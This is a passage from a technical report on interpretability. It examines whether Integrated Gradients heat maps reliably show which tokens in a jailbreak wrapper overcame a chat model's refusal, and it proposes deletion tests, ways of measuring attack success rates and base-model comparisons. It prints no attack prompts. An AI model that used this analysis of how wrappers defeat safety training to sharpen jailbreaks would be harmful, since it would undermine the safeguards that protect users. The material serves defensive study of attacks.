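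All three methods appear to beat IG, but the comparisons mix a change of path with a change of baseline. Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline. The two later papers used the mask token for their own methods, but only *Sequential Integrated Gradients* also used it for ordinary IG. The table lists the deletion scores on SST2, and more negative scores are again better.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | BERT |
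|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | −0.950 | −0.670 |
| Discretized IG (best version) | Padding | −1.259 | −0.879 |
| Uniform Discretized IG | Mask | −1.653 | −1.024 |
| IG | Mask | −1.96 | −0.981 |
| Discretized IG | Mask | −1.69 | −0.777 |
| Sequential IG | Mask | −2.02 | −1.19 |

On DistilBERT, changing IG's baseline from the padding token to the mask token improved its score by about 1.0, and changing its path to the one Discretized IG uses improved it by about 0.3. With the mask baseline, IG beat Discretized IG on all nine combinations of model and dataset. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

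The comparison in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* looks even weaker. Its results for IG on SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline, so much of its lead over IG probably comes from the baseline.

The rows come from different papers, whose test procedures may differ in detail. Gradient times input, which has no baseline, offers a rough check. On DistilBERT, it scored −0.402 in Sanyal and Ren's paper and −0.412 in the later one, so those results seem comparable. On BERT, it scored −0.502 and −0.263, so comparing results across papers is riskier for that model.

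A more basic limitation for jailbreaks is that the models tested were classifiers, apart from one BERT model that finds answers in a passage. On that model, Uniform Discretized IG barely improved on IG, scoring 0.742 against 0.732 in a similar deletion test for the start of the answer. Most chat models also lack the mask token that seems to have produced much of the gain. Bau Lab's course notes call Uniform Discretized IG more accurate than IG and recommend it for language tasks, which is more than this evidence supports.

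Later work has applied some of these methods to generative models, though not to settle which path is best. *Noiser* (2025) compares its own attribution method for large language models with others, including Sequential IG and zero-baseline IG. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour. It found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This is some evidence for using the straight-line path, at least over methods that use no path.

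### When the scores pile up on the first tokens

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the straight-line path in a generative model and got a result much less favourable to IG. They used a text that leads Llama-3.2 to predict "liberal" as the description of a person. The plain gradient of that word's logit pointed to "Columbia" in the text, but IG with a zero baseline gave disproportionately high scores to the earliest tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

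To find the cause, they plotted the length of each token's gradient at several values of α. Near α = 1, the lengths matched those of the plain gradient, as they must. At around α = 0.01, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. They were also large, so this part of the path dominated the integral. At intermediate values, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

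Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks. In attention, each position in the text collects information from itself and earlier positions, using weights that must add up to 1. The weights must add up to 1 even when a position has nothing useful to collect, so models often put the spare weight on the first few tokens, which every later position can see. Those tokens become sinks regardless of their meaning.

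The order of the text might produce a pile-up even without trained sinks. Close to the zero baseline, the normalised vectors in the first layer are tiny, so attention there spreads almost evenly over the available positions. As a rough calculation, take 100 tokens and two layers with perfectly even attention, and ignore everything else in the model. The influence of token t on the last position is then

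(1/100) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + ... + 1/100)

This is 0.052 for the first token, 0.007 for the 50th and 0.0001 for the last. Early tokens have higher values because more positions can attend to them.

The normalisation formula also suggests why the gradients were so large. With the illustrative values from before, a small change in an embedding's direction affects the first normalised vector about 20 times more at α = 0.01 than at the real prompt. Summing a token's signed scores leaves out the effects of changes in direction, because the path from zero changes only the embedding's length. Liu and colleagues combined the scores with the L2 norm, which includes those effects. Signed sums may therefore be less affected by the pile-up, but this needs testing.

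The paper's appendix shows this on a single example with one small model, and the claim that "Columbia" was the decisive word is based on how people read the text. The example is a reason to be cautious about zero baselines, but it gives little evidence of how often IG fails. The paper's benchmark, which covers many more texts, is discussed later with the other tests on language models.

A pile-up of attribution on the first tokens could make a jailbreak's heat map seriously misleading. If the baseline zeroes the entire conversation, the pile-up would inflate the scores of the formatting markers and the system prompt, which come first. Software usually scales the colours to the highest score, so if a marker scores 10 and a role-play phrase scores 0.5, the phrase appears at 5% strength and looks irrelevant.

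The opposite error is harder to notice. If the analyst hides the template's scores, the strongest colours may fall on the start of the user's message. In a prompt of the form [WRAPPER] [REQUEST], that is the start of the wrapper, so the map would seem to show that the opening of the role-play frame overcame the refusal, which is what most people expect. If the jailbreak is a string appended after the request, the same bias would make the string look weaker than it was.

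Keeping the real template in the baseline may reduce the problem, because the usual sink tokens then stay in place along the whole path. The choice of filler also matters, because some filler tokens can act as sinks themselves. Liu and colleagues avoided beginning-of-text and end-of-sequence tokens as filler in a deletion test for this reason, and end-of-sequence baselines call for similar caution.

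IG already computes the gradient at every step, so an analyst can check for a pile-up with little extra computation by measuring how much of each token's score comes from the first tenth of the path. If a token ranks high almost entirely because of that stretch, its score reflects how the model responds to a nearly empty prompt. Averaging the scores by position over many harmless prompts of similar length shows how much the early positions receive regardless of content. If the jailbreak still works with the request placed before the wrapper, the analyst can run IG on both orders to see whether the high scores move with the words or stay at the front.

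## How can one test whether the highlighted tokens drove the harmful reply?

To test whether the highlighted tokens drove the harmful reply, an analyst has to change those tokens, let the model write new replies, and compare them with its replies to the original prompt. Checks on steps, baselines and paths can show only that the IG scores are accurate and stable.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

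Tests of this kind are standard for text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads text x, and let r be the tokens that an explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing r greatly lowers the model's confidence. For sufficiency, a low value is good because it means that r alone keeps the confidence up. The two measures apply the earlier distinction between necessity and sufficiency to a group of tokens.

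Attribution scores only rank the tokens, so the tester has to choose how many to include in r. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results. They also ran the test on random rankings, 10 times for each dataset, which gives a baseline for judging the other scores. On film reviews, the tokens with the highest gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.142, while random tokens had 0.058, about 40% as much. On a fact-checking dataset, gradients scored better than random on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but slightly worse on sufficiency (0.136 against 0.122).

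### From a classifier's answer to a harmful reply

A jailbroken model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, so the test has to replace m(x) with A(x), the attack success rate (ASR) over many sampled replies to a single prompt x.

The edits should change only the wrapper's tokens and leave the request, the template and the system prompt intact. Deleting words from the request would lower A(x) simply because nothing harmful would be left to comply with. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) set a similar limit in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. In datasets that pair a question with a document, they never replaced tokens of the question, because the question tells the model what to do with the document.

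If T is the set of highlighted wrapper tokens, the two measures become

comprehensiveness = A(x) − A(x with T edited)

sufficiency = A(x) − A(x with all wrapper tokens outside T edited)

Testing sufficiency also requires the success rate of the bare request. If the model complies with 30% of attempts without any wrapper, a rate of 35% with only T added is no evidence that T contributed much. Like the request-preserving baseline, these tests don't work for an encoded or translated request.

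### How many replies to sample

Testing one reply per prompt isn't enough, because the result can change between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. These changes came partly from rounding differences in the hardware and partly from inconsistent labelling.

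Larsen recommends one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures. These numbers are for finding a request's usual label, and the requests had no jailbreak wrappers. Requests that the models complied with more often were also less stable, so a half-broken jailbreak probably needs more replies. Estimating a rate takes more too. The standard error of A(x) with N independent replies is

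√(A(x) × (1 − A(x)) / N)

At a true rate of 50%, this is 16 percentage points with 10 replies and 7 points with 50.

The rule for counting successes must also be the same before and after the edit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and argue that two ASRs are comparable only if the probabilities are worth comparing and the measurements are valid. Some studies sample several replies and count only the most harmful. Suppose a deletion lowers the chance of a harmful reply from 80% to 20%. If an analyst counts a success whenever at least one of ten replies is harmful, the rate falls from almost 100% to 89%, so a 60-point drop looks like an 11-point drop.

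### What the judge has to tell apart

Deleting tokens can stop a harmful reply in several ways, and only one of them supports the claim that those tokens overcame the refusal.

| The new reply is | What the edit probably did |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Removed nothing that the jailbreak needed |
| A refusal | Removed something that had held the refusal back |
| Incoherent | Damaged the prompt |
| Harmless because the request is gone | Left a readable prompt that leads elsewhere, such as a role-play that continues without the harmful content |

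A judge that only separates harmful from harmless would merge the last three rows, and some common judges do worse. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. On the 520 replies from Llama-3, the judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked as successes. The annotator was one of the researchers, and they present the labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

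The errors they describe would especially distort a deletion test. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and treats every reply without one as harmful. It would therefore count an incoherent reply as a successful attack, making the deleted tokens look irrelevant. A moderation tool that read only the reply flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator didn't count as harmful, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If deleting the highlighted tokens brought back such refusals, the tool would still report successful attacks. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harmful and checking the judge against a small set of human labels. For a deletion test, that set should include replies to edited prompts, because incoherent and off-topic replies are rarer when the prompt is unedited.

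### A protocol for jailbreaks

No published standard exists for this test. The following steps combine the measures above with the controls that jailbreaks seem to need.

1. Before running anything, fix the target score, the baseline, the number of tokens to edit, the types of edit and the judge's criteria. An analyst who tries several numbers of tokens and reports the best will find an effect by luck.
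2. Sample at least 50 fresh replies to the unedited prompt. The reply that first made the prompt count as a jailbreak shouldn't be among them, since a prompt that succeeds 30% of the time may have been picked because of one lucky success.
3. Edit the k wrapper tokens with the highest positive scores and sample the same number of replies.
4. Edit at least 20 random sets of k wrapper tokens, chosen to resemble the highlighted ones, and sample replies to each.
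5. Replace the harmful request with a similar harmless one and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Restore the harmful request, keep only the k highlighted tokens of the wrapper, and compare the result with keeping k random tokens and with the bare request.
7. Edit the k wrapper tokens with the most negative scores. If the signs are right, the model should comply at least as often as before.
8. Have the judge label every reply. It should see the plain request and the reply but not the wrapper, which might sway it too, and it shouldn't know which edit produced the reply.
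9. Repeat with other types of edit and on many jailbreaks.

The random sets in step 4 should match the highlighted tokens in number, word type, position and grouping. Highlighted tokens are often content words such as nouns and verbs, and deleting those damages almost any text more than deleting "the" or a comma. Position matters because the first few tokens may be attention sinks. If the highlighted tokens form a phrase, the random sets should be phrases of the same length, because 12 scattered deletions can spoil 12 sentences, while cutting a 12-word phrase may cleanly remove one. A later section describes the random control used in tests of the Token Highlighter defence.

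A token can get a high IG score merely because its embedding lies far from the baseline, so a test should also control for distance. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this type in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, although they applied IG to changes in a model's internal states, not to its input tokens. For each text, they switched off the five changes with the highest absolute scores and five random ones, and compared the effects with the scores. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another. Ranking the changes by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so IG predicted the effects better than size did, though not by much for the second model. The equivalent for a jailbreak prompt is to rank the wrapper's tokens by the distance between their embeddings and the baseline, edit the top k, and check whether editing IG's top k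 has a larger effect on the harmful reply.

The harmless requests in step 5 show whether the edited wrapper still works as text. They should differ from the harmful request as little as possible. To make such pairs, one can follow *First Token Matters* (2026), which uses a language model to rewrite each harmful prompt into a safe one. The model keeps the wording and structure and changes only what makes the prompt harmful, often a single noun. The study drops pairs with unequal numbers of tokens, which keeps every wrapper token in the same position in both prompts.

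### An invented example

Suppose an analyst deletes the 20 tokens with the highest IG scores from a jailbreak's 200-token wrapper. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Wrapper | Harmful | Refused | Incoherent | Request gone | Harmless version answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80% | 15% | 2% | 3% | 98% |
| Top 20 tokens deleted | 20% | 70% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 20 random tokens deleted | 60% | 25% | 8% | 7% | 94% |

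Deleting the top tokens lowers the ASR by 60 points. Deleting random tokens lowers it by 20, which is the cost of disturbing the wrapper at all. The difference is the part specific to the attribution:

A(x with random tokens edited) − A(x with top tokens edited) = 60% − 20% = 40 points

The other columns support the same reading. The lost successes mostly became refusals, and the model still answers the harmless version 95% of the time, so the shortened wrapper remains understandable. If the second row had shown 15% refusals and 60% incoherent replies, the ASR would still have been 20%, but the result would be weak evidence about which tokens had suppressed the refusal.

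With 10 independent replies in each row, the 40-point effect has a 95% margin of error of about 39 points, so it could be close to zero. With 50 replies in each row, the margin is about 18 points. This calculation treats the random row as a single prompt. With 20 random sets, the analyst should also check how much the sets differ, because one may include an important phrase by chance. If the ranking were worthless, the chance that the highlighted tokens would lower the ASR more than all 20 random sets is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

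The 40 points measure the effect of one edit on one prompt, with one model and one judge. They don't mean that the top tokens account for 40% of the jailbreak.

The test can fail for several reasons, and measuring the target score F on the edited prompts helps to separate them. If deleting the top tokens lowers F but leaves the ASR at 80%, IG found tokens that matter for F, but F is a poor proxy for harmful replies. This could easily happen if F scores an affirmative opening and the model was trained to recover from such openings. If neither F nor the ASR falls, the ranking may be wrong, but simple formulas show how it could also be right.

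### When deletion and IG disagree

In the earlier toy model, s = −2r + 3rw, IG and deletion disagreed about the request. For any model of the form

s = ar + bw + crw

with a baseline of zero, IG gives the request a + c/2 at r = w = 1, and deleting the request lowers s by a + c. With a = −2 and c = 3, these are −0.5 and 1. Deletion charges the whole interaction to whichever part goes first, while IG splits it. The protocol never deletes the request, but the same arithmetic applies to any two parts of a wrapper, so a single deletion can contradict an IG score that has no error in it.

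Redundancy is a more common worry. Another way to model the earlier wrapper with two interchangeable halves is

F = a + b − ab

where a and b, from 0 to 1, now stand for how far each part is present. Along the path from zero, the slope for a is 1 − b, which averages 0.5, so IG gives each part 0.5. Deleting one part still changes nothing, and deleting both lowers F from 1 to 0.

Two other formulas give the same IG scores but behave differently under deletion.

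| How the parts work | F | IG scores | F after deleting one part | F after deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | a + b − ab | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each adds half | (a + b)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | ab | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A safety team would act differently in each case. Blocking one part stops the jailbreak in the last row and does nothing in the first. IG can't distinguish them, and neither can a test that deletes both parts at once. Deleting the parts one at a time and then together does, through the quantity

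F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

which is −1 when either part is enough, 0 when the parts simply add up, and 1 when both are needed.

Deletion tests therefore have to cover groups of tokens. Redundancy may also exist inside the model. For each of four attacks, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) switched off the three internal features that the attack activated most strongly. This stopped none of the attacks, and the paper lists redundancy among the possible reasons.

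Testing every group of tokens is impractical, since a 200-token wrapper has 19,900 pairs alone. Splitting the wrapper into five phrases leaves 31 possible groups, which takes 1,550 replies at 50 per group. It takes fewer replies to delete phrases cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring one, and record the ASR after each deletion. If the ASR stays flat for two deletions and collapses at the third, deleting the third phrase alone can show whether the jailbreak depended on that phrase or whether any one of the three was enough.

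One can also search directly for a damaging group of tokens. Hase and colleagues compared IG and other attribution methods with random search, which tries many random groups and keeps the best. Each method was allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. On five datasets, random search found groups with much higher comprehensiveness than IG did, for example 87.4 against 34.0 points on a dataset of sentence pairs. Only a refined version of the search consistently beat random search. It starts from 10 random groups and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score. Both searches optimise the measure used to evaluate them, which gives them an advantage over IG.

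Such a search is still a useful benchmark for IG on a given jailbreak. If it finds 20 wrapper tokens whose removal cuts the ASR from 80% to 5%, and removing IG's top 20 only cuts it to 50%, the heat map missed something important. To save computation, the search can use the target score instead of sampled replies. The final comparison should use newly sampled replies, because a search through hundreds of groups will also find some that scored well by chance.

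### Are edited prompts a fair test?

Deleting words often produces out-of-distribution text, so a lower attack success rate might reflect how the model handles broken text rather than the loss of what the deleted words contributed.

Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a better argument than this. They point out that for one trained model, the cause of the change is clear because only the input changed. Their own complaint is that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs far from that data, the output and therefore the score depend partly on accidents such as the random initial weights. They imagine a model trained to rate the sentiment of single words, whose explanations come from replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, an input the model learned nothing about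 from its training data.

Their remedy is to train the model on such inputs by adding to each training batch copies of its texts with most of the tokens replaced. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on edited ones by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered many of the comprehensiveness scores, by up to 24 points for random search, which suggests that the earlier scores had partly measured how easily unusual inputs disrupted the model's predictions. The remedy suits someone building a new classifier, but not an analyst who wants to know why a released chat model complied, because retraining would produce a different model, on which the jailbreak might no longer work.

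The next best option is to choose edits that look normal to the model. Hase and colleagues tested five kinds of edit on BERT and RoBERTa, and the least disruptive were replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the model's attention. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) reports a very different result for Gemma-2b-instruct, a small chat model. The paper counts an edited text as out-of-distribution if the model assigns it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of edited film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution, with the range across three attribution methods.

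| Edit | Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model fills the gaps | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erase the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Hide them from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Put a mask token in their place | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Put an "unknown word" token in their place | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

The type of edit hardly mattered for the fine-tuned model, but for the chat model only fluent replacements stayed close to normal text. The type of edit also affected which attribution methods appeared faithful. With the chat model, rankings of the methods agreed well across the three gap-filling models tested, but poorly across the other types of edit. Plain deletion alone is therefore a risky basis for conclusions about a chat model.

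Fluent replacements can distort the results of jailbreak tests. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained their gap-filling models to push the text towards a different label, then measured how many tokens had to change before the label flipped. A model trained to do the equivalent for jailbreaks might insert words that provoke a refusal, and the ASR would then fall even if the deleted tokens had no effect. The gap-filler should therefore write neutral text, without any information about the purpose of the test. Fluency is also the wrong standard for an appended string of apparent nonsense, because replacing part of it with fluent prose makes the prompt more normal, and that alone might restore the refusal. Random controls for such strings should replace other parts of the same string in the same way.

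Averaging over many replacements avoids dependence on any single one. The attribution score in Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, is the logarithm of a ratio:

score of token i = log (p(reply | prompt) / p(reply | prompt with token i unspecified))

The denominator is the average probability of the reply over every token that could stand in position i, weighted by how plausible the model finds each token there. The tests covered seven harmless prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The method considers one token at a time, so if two phrases are redundant, each would still mask the other's effect. The computation also grows with the size of the vocabulary. The inputs may also be less normal than one would hope, since a similar averaging method was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best edit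 in classifier tests by Hase and colleagues.

No single edit can rule out that the model refuses because the edited prompt is strange, so for now it is best to use several, such as deletion, neutral rewriting and replacement with harmless role-play text of the same length. If all three restore refusals when applied to the highlighted tokens but not when applied to random ones, strangeness is an unlikely explanation, because the random edits are strange too. The analyst can check that the two sets of edited prompts are similarly strange by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. Even after a fluent edit, the surrounding words may still convey the deleted information, a problem discussed in the next section.

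The objection doesn't matter for some purposes. If a team plans to strip certain phrases from incoming prompts, for example, the model will receive exactly these edited texts, so the team needs to know how it responds to them.

### Comparing the safety-trained model with its base model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the prompt. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that explains what the model learned should change when the learned weights are replaced, but some methods produced almost the same map throughout.

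IG's result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of its scores. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the absolute scores still correlated in rank with the original ones. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because IG multiplies the gradient by the difference between input and baseline, which depends on the picture and not on the weights. In a second test, the researchers trained models on randomly shuffled labels, and the IG maps still clearly showed the shape of the input. A reader of a heat map of absolute values could therefore mistake the input's own structure for an explanation. The same may happen with a prompt, which is one more reason to keep the signs.

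A chat model with random weights produces nonsense, so it makes a weak comparison for jailbreaks. The base model, meaning the version before instruction and safety training, is more informative. It has the same architecture and usually the same vocabulary, and it knows the same language, but it hasn't learned to refuse in the way the chat model has. The check runs as follows:

1. Compute IG scores for the same jailbreak in both models, with the same template, target score, baseline and number of steps.
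2. Record the change in the target score between baseline and prompt for each model. If it is close to zero in the base model, the ranking there may be mostly noise.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of signed scores, using only the wrapper's tokens.
4. Compare it with the correlation between two similar baselines in the chat model alone, which shows how much the scores vary when the model stays the same.

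If the chat model's scores correlate at 0.85 across baselines and at 0.83 with the base model's scores, the heat map shows almost nothing specific to the safety training. It would then be a mistake to conclude that the top tokens defeated that training. They might still be important, because a base model can learn from ordinary text that certain role-play openings lead to compliant answers, and the chat model may have kept that association. One can check whether it did with the deletion test.

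A low correlation is also ambiguous, because the later training taught the model to follow instructions and use the chat template as well as to refuse. If the developer has released a version with instruction training but no safety training, it is the better comparison.

The results also depend on the examples. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task so that each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. A jailbreak version would put the wrapper next to a harmless passage of similar length and style. If the wrapper scores higher than the harmless passage in the chat model but not in the base model, that is better evidence than a low correlation on a prompt where the wrapper is the only thing to highlight.

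## How does Integrated Gradients fare in tests on language models?

The benchmarks in this section test IG on ordinary tasks, such as predicting the last word of a story or labelling a film review. None of them uses jailbreaks or requires anyone to judge whether a reply is harmful. IG ranks first in some tests and does worse than a random ranking in others, and much of the difference comes from how the tests work.

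### Zeroing the top tokens

Liu and colleagues, whose example of IG scores concentrated on the first tokens appeared earlier, also ran a larger test on two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, ranging from 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word readers can guess only if they have read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 pairs German text from TED talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last word of the translation.

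Each attribution method ranks the tokens of a passage. The researchers replace the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors and record Δ, the change in the log-probability of the correct last word. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines the three results:

AOPC = Σᵢ ½ × (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) × (Δᵢ + Δᵢ₊₁)

Here k is the share of tokens replaced. If the log-probability falls by 4, 6 and 8 at k = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the AOPC is ½ × 0.05 × (−10) + ½ × 0.10 × (−14) = −0.95. More negative values are better because they mean the prediction depended more on the replaced tokens.

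Liu and colleagues propose methods called Jacobian Scopes, which need only one gradient, taken at the real prompt. The model computes its logits as z = Wy, where y is the final hidden state and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For a fixed direction v, an input token's score is the length of the gradient of v · y with respect to that token's embedding. If v is the row of W for the correct word, the score is the length of the plain gradient of that word's logit, and they call this method Semantic Scope.

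Temperature Scope uses the direction of y as v, so it measures what affects the length of y. All the logits grow in proportion to that length, so a longer y makes the next-token distribution sharper. Zhang and colleagues used essentially the same score to find the image tokens that carried an attack.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y would alter the whole next-token distribution the most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of

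F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

where p is the list of next-token probabilities. A vocabulary of two words shows what this does. If the words have probabilities p and 1 − p and rows w₁ and w₂, the formula reduces to

F = p(1 − p) × (w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ

The leading direction is then w₁ − w₂, and Fisher Scope ranks tokens by how strongly they affect the difference between the two logits. Yin and Neubig recommended the same contrast, but their method required the analyst to name the two words. When a chat model's likely openings are mostly one refusal and one agreement, Fisher Scope might find the contrast without that input, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

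The table gives the AOPC for LAMBADA first and for translation second.

| Model | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.30 | −1.19 / −1.04 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.32 / −1.09 | −1.32 / −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.19 | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.17 / −0.76 | −1.17 / −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.25 | −1.71 / −1.36 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.86 / −1.38 | −1.77 / −1.38 |
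| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.20 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.55 / −1.20 | −1.41 / −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 / −0.41 | −0.69 / −0.87 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −1.66 / −1.29 | −1.67 / −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 / −0.18 | −1.50 / −1.34 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.78 / −0.99 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

IG beat the random ranking in all 12 cases, so its scores carry information about what the models relied on. But it clearly beat gradient times input only once, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it was the best method of all. The two methods practically tied on the Qwen models, and IG did much worse on Gemma-3 1B. These are poor results for a method that took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

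The Scopes do better, though often not by much. In 10 of the 12 cases, the best Scope significantly beat the best established method, but for Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA the mean difference was only 0.036. The comparison also favours the Scopes a little, because the best of three Scopes and the best of two rivals were chosen on the same passages used for the significance test. More surprisingly, Temperature and Fisher Scope do so well without using the correct word, although the AOPC measures only that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

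One proposed explanation for IG's win on Gemma-3 4B is the Gemma-3 architecture, in which most layers can attend only to nearby tokens. That may play a part, but IG did badly on the smaller model from the same family.

Both of the odd Gemma results disappeared when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding embeddings in place of zeros, which suggests another explanation. On Gemma-3 1B, IG scored −0.81 on LAMBADA and gradient times input −0.80. On the 4B model's translations, they scored −0.42 and −0.43, behind Temperature Scope at −0.48. The IG rankings were the same in both runs, so the differences came from how the edit affects the model. On Llama-3.2 3B, IG stayed far behind in both runs (−0.77 against −1.32 on LAMBADA with padding), which is better evidence that its ranking is weak.

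The benchmark also tests only one version of IG, with a zero baseline, 20 right-endpoint steps and the L2 norm. Liu and colleagues argue that attention sinks may distort this version. The summation rule may also hurt it, since 20 right-endpoint steps can miss most of the change close to a zero baseline, as calculated earlier. The norm ignores signs, so zeroing a highly ranked token may raise the correct word's probability instead of lowering it. The other gradient methods in the table use norms too, so this doesn't explain why IG trails them, but a signed version of IG might do better.

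### Metrics that reward keeping more words

Zeroing a fixed share of the tokens uses only the ranking of the scores, not their sizes. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two "soft" metrics that use both. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1 and treat each scaled score sᵢ as a probability. The sufficiency version, Soft-NS, keeps token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces it with a zero vector. The comprehensiveness version, Soft-NC, keeps the embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ. Both metrics then measure how far the next-token distribution has moved, relative to an input of all zeros.

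Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, object that the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, which differs between methods. Suppose a text has ten tokens. One method gives the decisive token 0.9 and the others 0.1, and another gives every token 0.8. The second method doesn't distinguish between the tokens, but in the sufficiency test it keeps eight of them on average, while the first keeps 1.8. The second can look better simply because the model sees more of the text. It can also look better in the comprehensiveness test, where it removes eight tokens on average instead of 1.8.

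The effect shows up on real film reviews. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and IG kept 18. Random scores also got a higher (better) Soft-NS, at 0.132 compared with 0.089 for IG.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.64 and 0.04, for instance, average 0.34. With α = ½ they become 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order of the tokens stays the same, and all methods now keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging over 15 random maskings each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

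They also propose their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. In each attention layer, the position that predicts the next token collects a value vector from its own token and every earlier one. Grad-ELLM multiplies each value vector by the gradient of the target logit with respect to the layer's attention output, weights the result by the similarity between the token's key vector and the position's query vector, and sets negative results to zero. It then adds the scores over a chosen number of layers. Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 6.45 seconds for IG.

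The corrected metrics give the following averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| IG | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Zeroing one token's representation at a time | 0.593 | 0.378 |
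| DeepLift | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

IG ranked third on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, below random scores. Its comprehensiveness was slightly above random on the two sets of film reviews but below random on the yes/no questions and both free-text tasks. The free-text tasks are the closest to a jailbroken reply, so the result is not encouraging, although the prompts were harmless.

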